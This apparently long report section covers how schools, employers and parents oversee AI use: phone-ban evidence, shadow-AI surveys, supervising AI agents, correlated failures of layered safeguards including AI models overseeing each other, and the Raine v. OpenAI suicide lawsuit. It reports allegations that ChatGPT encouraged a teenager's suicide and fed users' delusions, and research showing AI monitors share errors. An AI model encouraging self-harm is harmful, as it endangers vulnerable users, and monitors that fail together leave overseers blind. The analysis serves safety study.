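School phone bans lead to a mostly temporary rise in suspensions. In the Florida district, suspensions more than doubled in the month after schools began punishing phone use, compared with the month before. Over the first year, in-school suspensions rose by roughly 20% relative to the comparison schools, and by about 30% among Black pupils. By the second year the rise had mostly faded, though less so in middle and high schools. The national pouch study found the same pattern.

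Some of the rise probably occurred because a new rule creates a new offence. Pupils without phones may also find other ways to misbehave. Either explanation should worry a school about to start punishing AI use, particularly if it bases accusations on an AI detector.

The Florida ban also cut unexcused absences, and Figlio and Özek estimate that the drop explains nearly half of the gain in test scores in middle and high schools. Allcott and colleagues found almost no change in attendance nationally.

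#### Wellbeing

The evidence on wellbeing is the least settled. In the national pouch study, pupils' reported wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year after adoption, but by the second year it was 0.16 above its starting point. That gain is larger than the 0.09 that Allcott and others found when adults gave up Facebook for four weeks. But the schools observed for longer had adopted pouches earlier and may differ from the rest, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge in the pouch study. They found no clear effect on online bullying, which surprised Brian Jacob, one of the researchers, because many teachers and pupils had blamed it on phones at school.

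Goodyear and colleagues found no meaningful difference in pupil wellbeing between English schools with restrictive and permissive phone policies. The gap was half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, and the margin of error excluded a difference of three points, the smallest that researchers consider meaningful. Sixteen of the 20 restrictive schools let pupils keep their phones in their bags, so the study provides little evidence about phone pouches. Only 96 of the 1,341 schools in the sampling frame were permissive, and they may be unusual in other ways.

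### Why phones are the easier case

Burland and colleagues found that strict phone bans, such as locking phones in pouches or collecting them centrally, cut misuse more than any other kind of rule. When phones are locked away, teachers don't have to catch pupils using them. Weaker rules asked pupils to keep their phones out of sight and not use them. Nearly all AI rules likewise rely on pupils to comply. Teachers can see a phone in class, but they aren't in the room when pupils do homework.

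AI rules are also harder to state than phone rules. A phone ban is the same in every lesson, while a chatbot may be welcome in history and count as cheating in English. A pupil can break an AI rule with a single question, without any change on her screen that a passing teacher would notice. In the Schwamm survey, 83% of teenagers said their school had a school-wide phone policy, and 12% said it was up to individual teachers. For AI, the most common policy is to leave the decision to the teacher.

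Pupils can still use laptops when schools lock away their phones. In the same survey, 94% of teenagers used a laptop or tablet issued by their school. Jacob suspects that some pupils switched to another device when the pouches came in, while others went back to passing notes and daydreaming, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026). A school could take the laptops away as well, but it would then lose the tools it bought them for. Pouches also don't restrict phone use after school, when pupils do their homework.

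Schools could move more graded writing into the classroom, where teachers can watch pupils write. That would make the AI rule about as enforceable as the phone rule, but it would take lesson time and mean giving up long essays that pupils develop over several days.

AI rules might affect learning much more than phone bans, which had a tiny effect. A phone takes a pupil's attention for a few minutes, but a chatbot can do the whole assignment. A rule that kept pupils doing their own thinking might therefore help them learn, though it might do harm if it also kept them from a good tutor. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb point out in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that schools are adopting AI tools faster than researchers can evaluate them. As with phone bans, enforcing AI rules is easier than improving marks through them. Phone bans largely solved enforcement and still produced little change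 in marks, and schools haven't got as far as enforcing AI rules.

The averages matter less for the girl asking about meals. A phone-free school day gives her some hours when she can't ask ChatGPT about food, and perhaps more time with friends who might notice that she isn't eating lunch. None of the studies could detect a benefit like that if it reached only one pupil in a thousand.

### Rules that pupils helped to write

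When nobody can see pupils breaking a rule, its success depends on whether they think it is fair. Many don't think phone bans are fair. In a Pew survey, 41% of American teenagers supported banning phones during class and 73% opposed banning them all day, Scientific American reported.

In a study by Schwamm and colleagues, 20% of teenagers who said pupils had no part in writing their school's phone policy called it "not at all reasonable", compared with 9% of those who said pupils had been completely involved. Of those who reported complete involvement, 65% found the policy very or completely reasonable. Overall, 58% of the teenagers reported little or no pupil involvement.

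The survey can't show that consultation caused the approval. Schools that consult their pupils may end up with milder rules, and teenagers who like their school may be more likely to remember being consulted. Pupils who find a rule reasonable may also still break it when unsupervised. But consultation takes little effort, and pupils' acceptance should matter more for AI than for phones because schools have so few other ways to enforce AI rules.

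GeekWire reported that teenagers advising University of Washington researchers wanted phone rules to be the same across the whole school, rather than varying by teacher or class, with leniency for pupils who have medical needs or responsibilities outside school. The researchers' surveys covered roughly 4,400 people, including pupils and teachers. If teenagers feel the same about AI, where a complaint about inconsistency seems at least as natural, they would like the policy that Britten found most often less than any other.

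Leaving people out can also stop a policy from taking effect. After New York City published its draft AI rules in March 2026, hundreds of parents testified against them and teachers organised for a moratorium. The education department paused the draft and had still not issued new rules at the end of August, with classes about to resume.

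## Do workers follow their employers' AI rules?

Many workers break their employers' AI rules. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 44% of employees who use AI at work had done so at least once. Employers have more power to enforce rules than schools do, because they can own the laptop, read the logs and dismiss people. But anyone with a phone can paste a customer's email into a chatbot within seconds, and most people who do so seem to be trying to get their work done.

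### How an employer oversees AI

Oversight at work usually starts with an acceptable-use policy. A good one tells staff which AI tools they may use, what information they may put into them, and which answers a person must check before anyone acts on them. A garden centre's handbook, for example, might forbid staff to paste customer emails into ChatGPT but give them no approved way to answer those emails faster.

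Larger employers back the policy with technology. They buy business accounts for a chatbot such as Microsoft's Copilot and control which files each employee can open, which also limits what the employee's chatbot can read. They log who used which service. Many install data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information leaving the company and can record or block it. They also train staff, ask managers to review work that AI helped produce, and discipline people who ignore the policy.

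Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people, mostly senior staff, at 27 Australian organisations that supply water, energy or communications. Most of the organisations combined several controls. One showed a warning screen about sensitive data, and another turned off riskier features such as AI agents but left the chatbot running. At a third, the data loss software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or about 60 every working day. A small business such as a garden centre may have no one to review that many alerts.

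Staff can also cause problems while following every rule. Software suppliers add AI features to products that the employer approved years earlier, sometimes with little notice. One interviewee described an AI analysis that revealed private details such as a colleague's pay, even though the employee had permission to see all the underlying data. Before AI, that information was fairly safe because it was scattered across files and nobody had the patience to piece it together.

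### How many workers break the rules

The University of Melbourne survey behind the 44% figure ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. Among employees who used AI at work, 48% had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. Of these employees, 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

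These figures include everyone who gave any answer other than "never". Excluding people who answered "rarely", the share breaking rules falls from 44% to 31%, and the share uploading company information falls from 48% to 34%. But people tend to play down their own misconduct even in anonymous surveys, so the true figures could be higher.

Only 41% of employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Another 6% said it had a ban, 34% said it had neither, and 19% did not know. Employees without an AI policy can still break an older rule, for example by pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot.

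The 2026 figures are higher, but they come from companies with something to sell. PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems, commissioned *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed employees about personal AI tools. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm that helped fund the Melbourne study, also has a commercial interest. Its American firm quoted the survey in *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), which ends with a list of services for managing the problem. The university's researchers say they worked independently of KPMG.

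| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who use AI at work | Ever using AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% |
| PagerDuty | Office staff outside IT who have used AI for work, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million in four countries | Using AI tools they believed company policy did not allow | 66% |
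| Gartner | Employees in 40 countries whose company gives them AI | Also using personal AI tools for business tasks | 88% |

The differences in wording affect what these figures show. Some employers allow personal accounts for harmless jobs such as drafting a speech, so Gartner's 88% is not a count of rule-breakers. Gartner's Australian figure is similar, at 86%, but seems to rest on fewer than 200 people. PagerDuty asked about the policy as workers understood it, and some may have been wrong.

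Another PagerDuty result should make readers cautious about the whole survey. Of the people who had used forbidden tools, 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If that were accurate, almost a third of office staff who use AI for work would have faced such consequences, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted an automatic email from the IT department.

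A widely quoted MIT study, described in Fortune (2026), found staff using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The figures do not show how many workers do this, because a company with only a handful of such users would presumably count. Fortune also reports that some workers have since given up AI tools because they fear for their jobs if the tools work too well. Unofficial AI use could therefore fall at some companies for reasons unrelated to their rules.

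### Why people break rules they know

Saving time is the most obvious reason workers use their own AI tools. In PagerDuty's survey, 45% of those who had brought a tool from home to work said they did so because they saw it could make them more efficient. Gartner found that employees who combined company and personal tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving a lot of time as those who used only the company's. This may be because the personal tools are better, or because keen users both save more time and use more tools.

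Many policies also arrived late. One Australian interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that by the time the rules came in, "people were already using ChatGPT", and that they had kept using it. Some of these organisations plan their spending four or five years ahead, but most employers first had to decide about ChatGPT within a few years of its release. A few managers knowingly tolerated unapproved tools until they could pay for an approved one.

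Some workers look beyond approved tools because those tools can't do the job. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get round the limits of company-approved tools. The Australian interviewees described databases from the 1980s and AI that could not handle the organisation's own data, so staff looked elsewhere. Workers also trust their own judgment, and 72% in the PagerDuty survey thought they understood how to use AI in their job better than the team that manages AI for the company. Some of them are probably right, since the IT department has never done their job.

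The most damaging reason workers break AI rules may be what they see their bosses do. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company had different AI rules for its leaders or applied the rules to them differently, and 78% of senior leaders agreed. Senior leaders were also more likely than the average respondent to say they would rather use AI quietly than ask and be refused (46% against 39%). In Australia, staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, whatever the written policy required.

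### Bans and approved alternatives

In the Melbourne survey, among employees who use AI, uploading sensitive or copyrighted material to public tools was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%). The figure was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. This pattern seems at first to show that bans backfire. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective and that policies do not guarantee compliance.

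That conclusion is reasonable, but the figures don't show that bans cause uploads. Employers are more likely to ban AI after a leak or when they handle secrets, and staff at those companies have more sensitive material to upload. The percentages also leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using AI at all.

Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 people. One has no AI policy and 600 AI users, 33% of whom upload sensitive material, which makes 198 people. The other bans AI and has only 250 users, but 67% of them upload sensitive material, which makes 168. On the survey's percentages, a ban would reduce the number of people uploading sensitive material if it cut the number of AI users by a little more than half. Whether bans do that is unsettled, because nobody has published how many people stop using AI when their employer bans it.

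Only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. This is the best evidence for a ban, though the organisation's managers could only report what they had seen. Interviewees elsewhere warned that blocking pushes people onto their own phones, where the company can't see what they do or talk to them about it. Network filters also can't stop an employee from photographing a screen.

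Most of the organisations relied on an approved substitute, usually Copilot, and several restricted public chatbots only after the substitute was ready. Interviewees thought this reduced the risk, but people kept using public tools alongside the approved one, which is consistent with Gartner's 88% figure. Moving even some work into a business account still helps, because the employer can set the terms for the data there.

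All of this evidence comes from surveys and managers' impressions. A company with 40 offices could get better evidence by introducing the approved chatbot in 20 of them, chosen at random, six months before the others, and comparing how much confidential material staff in each group sent to public tools. It would need anonymous questionnaires as well as network logs, because the logs would miss what staff sent from their phones.

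### What computer security research suggests

Researchers were studying why employees ignore computer rules long before chatbots, and there is much more evidence on that question than on AI rules. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, pooled 25 studies of factors associated with following security policies. The table shows the strength of some of these associations, with zero meaning none.

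| What the employee reports | Strength of link with compliance |
|---|---|
| A favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| A belief that others expect compliance | 0.54 |
| Commitment from top management | 0.47 |
| A belief that the company would detect a breach | 0.41 |
| An expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Severe punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards for complying | 0.05 |

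The chance of being caught mattered much more than the harshness of the penalty. A manager who talks to an employee about a risky upload the same week may therefore achieve more than an unenforced threat of dismissal. Given the link with top management's commitment, it also looks like a serious problem that 81% think their leaders live by different AI rules.

These numbers probably overstate how much attitudes drive behaviour. Nearly all the studies measured what people intended to do, and people who have just said on a questionnaire that following the rules is worthwhile are likely to say they plan to follow them. The links were also weaker for rules about one particular technology. The link with what others expected had a strength of 0.63 for general security policies and 0.20 for specific ones, and an AI policy is closer to the specific kind. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information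 Security*, a review of 14 such factors, found that most of the reliable effects were weak.

Later work supports the main point. *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) combined 183 studies and found that informal controls, such as group norms and self-control, generally predicted compliance better than formal ones. Formal rules still helped, partly by shaping the norms. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) found that sanctions had an overall effect, but a stronger one on malicious behaviour such as sabotage than on well-meant rule-breaking. Most shadow AI is well meant, so threats should work less well against it than against theft.

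Training is the usual alternative to threats, and one very large experiment has tested it in a related field, phishing prevention. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link that steals a password or installs harmful software. Many employers send fake ones to their own staff and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of this training at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

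The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. Four groups got different kinds of training when they clicked, from a page of tips to an interactive quiz about the email that had fooled them. The fifth, a control group, saw only an error page. Every group received the same mix of emails, which mattered because click rates varied widely, from under 2% of recipients for a message about an Outlook password to 31% for one about holiday policy.

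The click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. Employees who had recently finished the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The main reason seems to be that few employees paid attention. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be partly because conscientious people are more likely to finish lessons, although people who finished the plain page of tips showed no such benefit. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller trial in which an email warning of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training.

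The experiment is fairly good evidence that if an employer added an AI module to the annual course, most people would click through it. It is weaker evidence about the effect on leaks, because phishing works by deceiving people, whereas many workers know that they are breaking an AI rule. Small improvements also matter more with AI, because each confidential file kept out of a chatbot helps on its own, while a phishing attacker may need only one careless click out of 10,000.

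Training could still help the many workers who do not know what their employer allows. In the Australian study, training courses covered data handling but rarely mentioned shadow AI. A short warning when someone opens a public chatbot would probably reach more people than a yearly course.

### When staff direct AI agents

An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a reply sees it before the customer does. If an AI agent reads the inbox, answers customers and issues refunds itself, the customer may see the reply first, and the employer has to supervise what the software does as well as what staff type into it.

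If an agent answers 200 emails a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly seven hours. Reviewing one in ten takes 40 minutes, but if the agent gets 1% of its emails wrong, it makes two mistakes a day and the reviewer finds one about every five days. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds above a certain amount, and to sample the rest. Even then, reviewers have to pay attention, and 66% of AI users in the Melbourne survey had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

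The employer also needs someone who can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose the garden centre's manager sets up an agent that starts refunding every customer whose plants have died, whatever the reason. She can stop it herself if she is at her desk. If she is on holiday, how easily someone else can stop it depends on how she set it up. An administrator can cancel the agent's login without affecting anyone else if it has its own, but if it uses hers, the quickest way to stop it also locks her out of the company's systems. The AI company could suspend the account, but it has no way of knowing that the refunds are a mistake.

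Stopping the agent may also leave problems behind, for example if it has promised customers money but not sent it. Whoever takes over needs a record of every action the agent took, so the employer has to start keeping logs before anything goes wrong.

An agent that an employee connects without permission would be harder to deal with. If the girl linked her own ChatGPT account to the shop's mailbox, the manager could cut it off by changing the mailbox password, if she knew about the link, but she could not delete the customer messages already copied into the girl's account.

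The Australian managers reported no unapproved agents, but their interviews ended in April 2026, and agents have improved quickly since. The managers also described technical staff who could install anything they liked, and colleagues who had built their own AI systems for searching company documents and told nobody until they wanted to share them. Okta's survey *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found a wide gap between executives' confidence in agents and the way employees use them. Okta sells login and access software, so it profits from worry about that gap, but its finding is consistent with what the Australian managers described.

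### What employers can do that parents cannot

An employer can own the device and network that its workers use for AI, and hold the contract with the AI company. Unlike a teenager with a linked account, an employee can't take her company account out of the company's control, and a large employer may be able to read what she types. A company can also pay a specialist to monitor thousands of accounts and make following the rules a condition of the job.

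Employers lose those advantages when people use their own equipment. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used a personal device to complete work with AI, and an employer has less control over such a device than a parent has over a phone they pay for. Tighter control also has drawbacks. In the Melbourne survey, about two in five employees at organisations that use AI said it had increased the monitoring of staff. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may read monitoring as a sign of distrust, and employees who feel distrusted have more reason to hide what they do.

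Punishment can also lead workers to hide their AI use. A third of the AI users in PagerDuty's survey said avoiding scrutiny from managers was a reason they might do so. In IT Brew's *Shadow AI still a problem*, PagerDuty's chief information officer said that punishing people is not the solution. An employer that wants to hear quickly about a leaked customer list has to make it safe for the person who leaked it to speak up, much as a parent has to make it safe for a child to admit a mistake.

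Employers also look for different dangers. Their software and policies mostly protect the company's data, customers and reputation. The garden centre has good reason to care about the customer emails in the girl's ChatGPT account, but it should not read her questions about food there. Its manager could deal with the emails by opening a business account and spending part of a Saturday morning showing her how to use it.

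## Do these layers catch what a company's safeguards miss?

Oversight by parents, schools and employers matters most when the chatbot has failed. An alert to a teenager's parents is a useful extra if ChatGPT has recognised that she is in danger and persuaded her to see a doctor, but it may be her only chance of help if ChatGPT has missed the danger. How many of the missed cases parents, schools and employers catch depends partly on whether their oversight fails for the same reasons as the chatbot.

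### The arithmetic of two layers

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers gives the share of dangerous conversations that get past both only if the second layer is as good at catching the conversations the chatbot missed as the ones the chatbot caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people recommend adding layers without working out how much each one helps.

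Adding safeguards helps much less when they tend to fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

For family oversight, the five-step chain reduces to three factors:

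share of missed cases intercepted = uptake × chance the danger is detected × chance the adult acts usefully

Here "detected" includes informing the adult. All three factors must describe the conversations the chatbot missed, not conversations in general.

Suppose a chatbot misses 250 of 1,000 conversations that warrant a crisis referral, close to the rate in the October test of ChatGPT for Teens. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. An independent alert detects 70% of the missed cases, while an alert that relies on the same detection that failed flags only 20%. Half of the adults who receive an alert act usefully.

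| Uptake | Cases parents intercept, independent alert | Cases parents intercept, alert sharing the chatbot's detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2 or 3 |
| 90% | 79 | 23 |

Raising uptake multiplies the number of cases parents intercept by nine, and making the alert independent multiplies it by three and a half. Even in the best case, 171 of the 250 get no help from a parent. If teenagers linked accounts at the rate they did on Snapchat, parents would intercept fewer than one case with either alert.

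A company could truthfully advertise that its alerts detect 70% of dangerous conversations even if they catch few of the ones its chatbot misses. For example, if the chatbot handled 750 of 1,000 dangerous conversations well and missed the other 250, alerts that flagged 650 of the first group and 50 of the second would detect 70% overall but only 20% of those the chatbot missed. Parents need to know what share of the missed conversations the alerts catch, and no chatbot company appears to publish it.

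The assumption that half of adults act usefully has some support. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, a paid app that scans a child's messages, social media and browsing. About 70% saw the alert within five minutes, and 76% asked their child directly about suicidal thoughts. About a third searched the home for dangerous items or locked them away, and nearly a third limited the child's phone use. Before the alert, 32% had not known of any risk.

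Those parents were unusually motivated, since they paid for the app and more than half had been suicidal themselves at some point. The 76% also excludes 73 parents who were not worried by the alert. Counting them as parents who didn't ask would lower the figure to about 57%. That may be too low, because the app deliberately sends doubtful alerts and some of those parents were probably right not to worry.

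### When one fault disables several protections

Nuclear engineers have studied common-cause failures for decades. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that they can be a major cause of failure in systems with many backups, and gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. The emergency pumps started as designed, but closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators, so another pump behind the same valves would not have helped.

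Common-cause failures are rare, so a single plant learns little from its own records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to share those records. Chatbot companies don't appear to have anything similar for crises their safeguards missed.

Several of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers look separate on the settings page but depend on a single judgment by OpenAI about the user's age. If the company's software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she loses her content limits, quiet hours and safety notifications together, even if her account is linked to a parent's. A second account that her parents don't know about would also defeat all these controls at once.

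The parental alert is therefore partly the same layer as the chatbot's own safeguards. The overlap isn't complete, because the model can recognise the danger and still leave a hotline out of its reply. So the 20% in the example may be too pessimistic, though the October test results aren't encouraging.

#### Using a second AI as the check

A company might make its alert more independent by having a different model read the conversations, but research suggests that this helps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they come from the same developer or share a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models improve, and that the trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

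The problem also arises when AI writes code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed together.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested whether reading AI overseers' internal activity, instead of their written verdicts, would reduce the errors they share. When two overseers accept the same false claim, nothing prompts anyone to check it again. Pairs of overseers both accepted 13.3% of false claims based on their written verdicts and 9.1% based on their internal activity. The rate fell only because the internal readings were more accurate, and the overseers' errors overlapped at least as much as before.

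None of these experiments tested messages from distressed teenagers. If their results carry over, a school that buys monitoring software from another company gets a more independent check than OpenAI's own alert provides, but the software may still miss the indirect remarks that ChatGPT misses.

#### People can share a fault too

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before the first gives it to a child. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5% of those cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

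Requiring nurses to double-check doses made little difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took over six minutes. When nurses chose to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were 29% lower. These nurses may have looked harder because they had a reason to, although nurses who volunteer for checks may also be more careful in general.

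*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and a belief that the risk was low led nurses to skip checks. It also warns that two checkers may each pay less attention because the other is there.

A parent with a linked account is in a position similar to the second nurse's. If the girl's father hears nothing from OpenAI, he may not ask why she is so tired.

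### Which layers fail separately

The more independent forms of oversight don't need ChatGPT's software to understand a conversation or guess an age.

| Layer | Relies on the chatbot company's software? | What the adult has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety notification | Yes, to judge the danger and the age | Link accounts, then respond |
| ChatGPT's quiet hours | Yes, for the age and the account | Set them once |
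| Bedtime limit on the phone itself | No | Set it once, then resist requests to lift it |
| Phone left downstairs at night | No | Enforce it every evening |
| Teacher reading a pupil's work | No, unless a chatbot does the reading | Read each assignment |
| Parent noticing a change in mood | No | Pay attention most days |

A bedtime limit on the phone still works if a teenager has given ChatGPT a false birth year or moved to another chatbot, but it takes no account of what they type. Limits on total time would do even less. OpenAI's teenage users average under 15 minutes a day, according to the company's first report on them, as described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. A limit of an hour a day would not affect most of them.

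A teacher who can't see a student's chats might still notice that her work has got worse, that she has written something troubling in an essay, or that she doesn't eat at lunch. But this check is less independent of AI if the teacher has a chatbot mark the essays.

Parents are well placed to notice a change in mood, but they often don't know when their child is thinking about suicide. Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts*, interviewed 5,137 American adolescents aged 11 to 17, along with a parent or other adult for each. Half of the parents whose child had thought about suicide didn't know. The figures in *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* imply that about six in ten didn't, though that study seems to have covered far fewer families.

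Even so, unreliable parents can help more children than a good alert that few families have. If parents notice only one in five of the 250 missed cases, and half of those parents act usefully, they help 25 children. That detection rate is well below the one in the Jones study, which asked about a child's whole life. Yet 25 is about ten times as many children as the shared-detection alert reaches at 10% uptake, and no family has to switch anything on. Dung and Mai argue more generally that in AI safety research, a technique that fails often but for different reasons than the others can deserve priority over a more reliable one that duplicates them.

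A parent, a teacher and a manager shouldn't be counted as three independent layers, though, because one person's secrecy can defeat all of them. A girl who hides how little she eats from her parents will probably hide it from her teachers too. Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people who had hurt themselves or thought about suicide had never told a parent, and in which they told friends more often than adults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, in a much larger context, that independence must be investigated, not inferred from the number of checks or institutions.

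Secrecy is also the best reason to keep the company's alerts despite their faults. The girl may tell ChatGPT what she hides from everyone else, so the company's software could catch a problem that the people around her can't. Adults, in turn, can notice weight loss in a girl who never mentions it to a chatbot, so the two kinds of layer are worth combining.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random, when risk depends on how a whole system is put together. The objection is especially strong for teenagers, because those who want privacy look for the blind spots.

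### Protections that need someone to act every time

Injury researchers distinguish active measures, which depend on what people do, from passive ones, which are built into the surroundings. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* counts education and enforcement as active, and changes to the road as passive. A lesson on crossing the road protects a child when she remembers it, while a speed bump slows nearly every car.

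In practice the difference is one of degree. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* places health measures on a scale of how much effort each person must make to benefit. A related scheme, the health impact pyramid, ranks changes to people's default conditions above counselling and education. According to *Tackling the complexity of obesity in the US*, such changes generally help more people at a lower cost per person. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* applies the same idea to inequality, starting from the premise that measures reach more people when they demand less of each person.

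That scale makes most family oversight look fragile. Parents have to keep checking a weekly list of topics, collecting a phone every evening and asking about homework, even in weeks when they are ill or working nights. Defaults set by the AI company don't need this effort, but they share the company's faults. Few protections are both independent of the chatbot and easy to keep going. The closest are phones that come with a bedtime limit already on for children and schools that lock phones away each morning. Even these would fall short if, like British home internet filters, they covered too few of the places where children run into trouble.

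### Harms that nobody is placed to catch

Some people have no overseer. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute, and most are presumably adults. An adult in distress has no parent with a linked account, so uptake is zero and the formula gives zero however good the alert is. Employers don't fill the gap, since they mostly watch for leaked data. The girl's father would stop receiving notifications on her eighteenth birthday, even if she still wasn't eating properly.

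Fowler (2026) counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). If the user was an adult living alone, the company's safeguards may have been the only ones in place.

Oversight also does little about tools that people use outside any institution. Someone can run a downloaded model on a home computer, with no account to link, no administrator and no company reviewing the conversations. A school or employer can forbid such a model on its own machines. A parent could find it on the family computer, but would have to know what to look for.

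The arrangement can also do harm when the overseer is the danger. If a teenager is distressed because her father hits her, a safety notification may go to him. Even well-meaning parents can make things worse, and about a quarter of the parents in the Burke survey thought the alert had damaged their child's trust in them. At work, a manager with access to chat logs could use them to find out who has been asking about a union.

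An overseer can also be the one misusing the AI. The owner of a small firm who uses a chatbot to write fake invoices probably also administers the account, and nobody inside the firm will report it. The useful independent checks on this kind of misuse are outside the firm. A bank that holds a suspicious payment, for instance, can stop the fraud without knowing that a chatbot wrote the invoice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layers of defence that include controls outside the AI model, but warns that layering is unlikely to be sufficient on its own.

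## Who is held responsible when these layers fail?

American courts have so far mostly held the companies responsible, at least for social media. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles both found against Meta in March 2026, and in August the company agreed to pay the states billions of dollars. No jury appears to have decided a case about a chatbot yet. In the best-known chatbot case, OpenAI's defence relies partly on its rule that a child needs a parent's permission to use ChatGPT.

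### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and offered to help him write a suicide note.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. In four of them, Adam's parents allege that the product's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the dangers, pleading each point once as strict liability and once as negligence. Under strict liability they have to prove that the product was defective, even if OpenAI was careful, while under negligence they have to prove that the company wasn't careful enough. The other three are for unfair business practices, the parents' own loss, and the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

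The parents blame OpenAI but also want more power for parents. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that in their suit, they ask for age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI announced its parental controls after the family sued, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

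In November 2025 OpenAI replied that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, Futurism reported. It said he wasn't supposed to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, or for suicide or self-harm at all, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It accused the family of quoting his chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reported. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used the chatbot as OpenAI programmed it to work.

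The most important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". Broadly, misuse defeats a product claim in California only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have expected it. Misuse that the maker could have expected may reduce what the company pays, but it doesn't end the case. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm makes it harder to argue that such use was unforeseeable, since companies rarely forbid uses they haven't thought of.

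The permission rule looks even weaker. Only the child makes the promise, and California lets minors back out of most contracts. It's also unclear what permission would have changed. If Adam's parents had given it, they would have known that he used ChatGPT, but in April 2025 they could not have linked an account or received a notification, because OpenAI had not built either feature.

OpenAI has a better argument about causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury that hears about the rest of Adam's life may decide that the chatbot mattered less than the plaintiffs allege.

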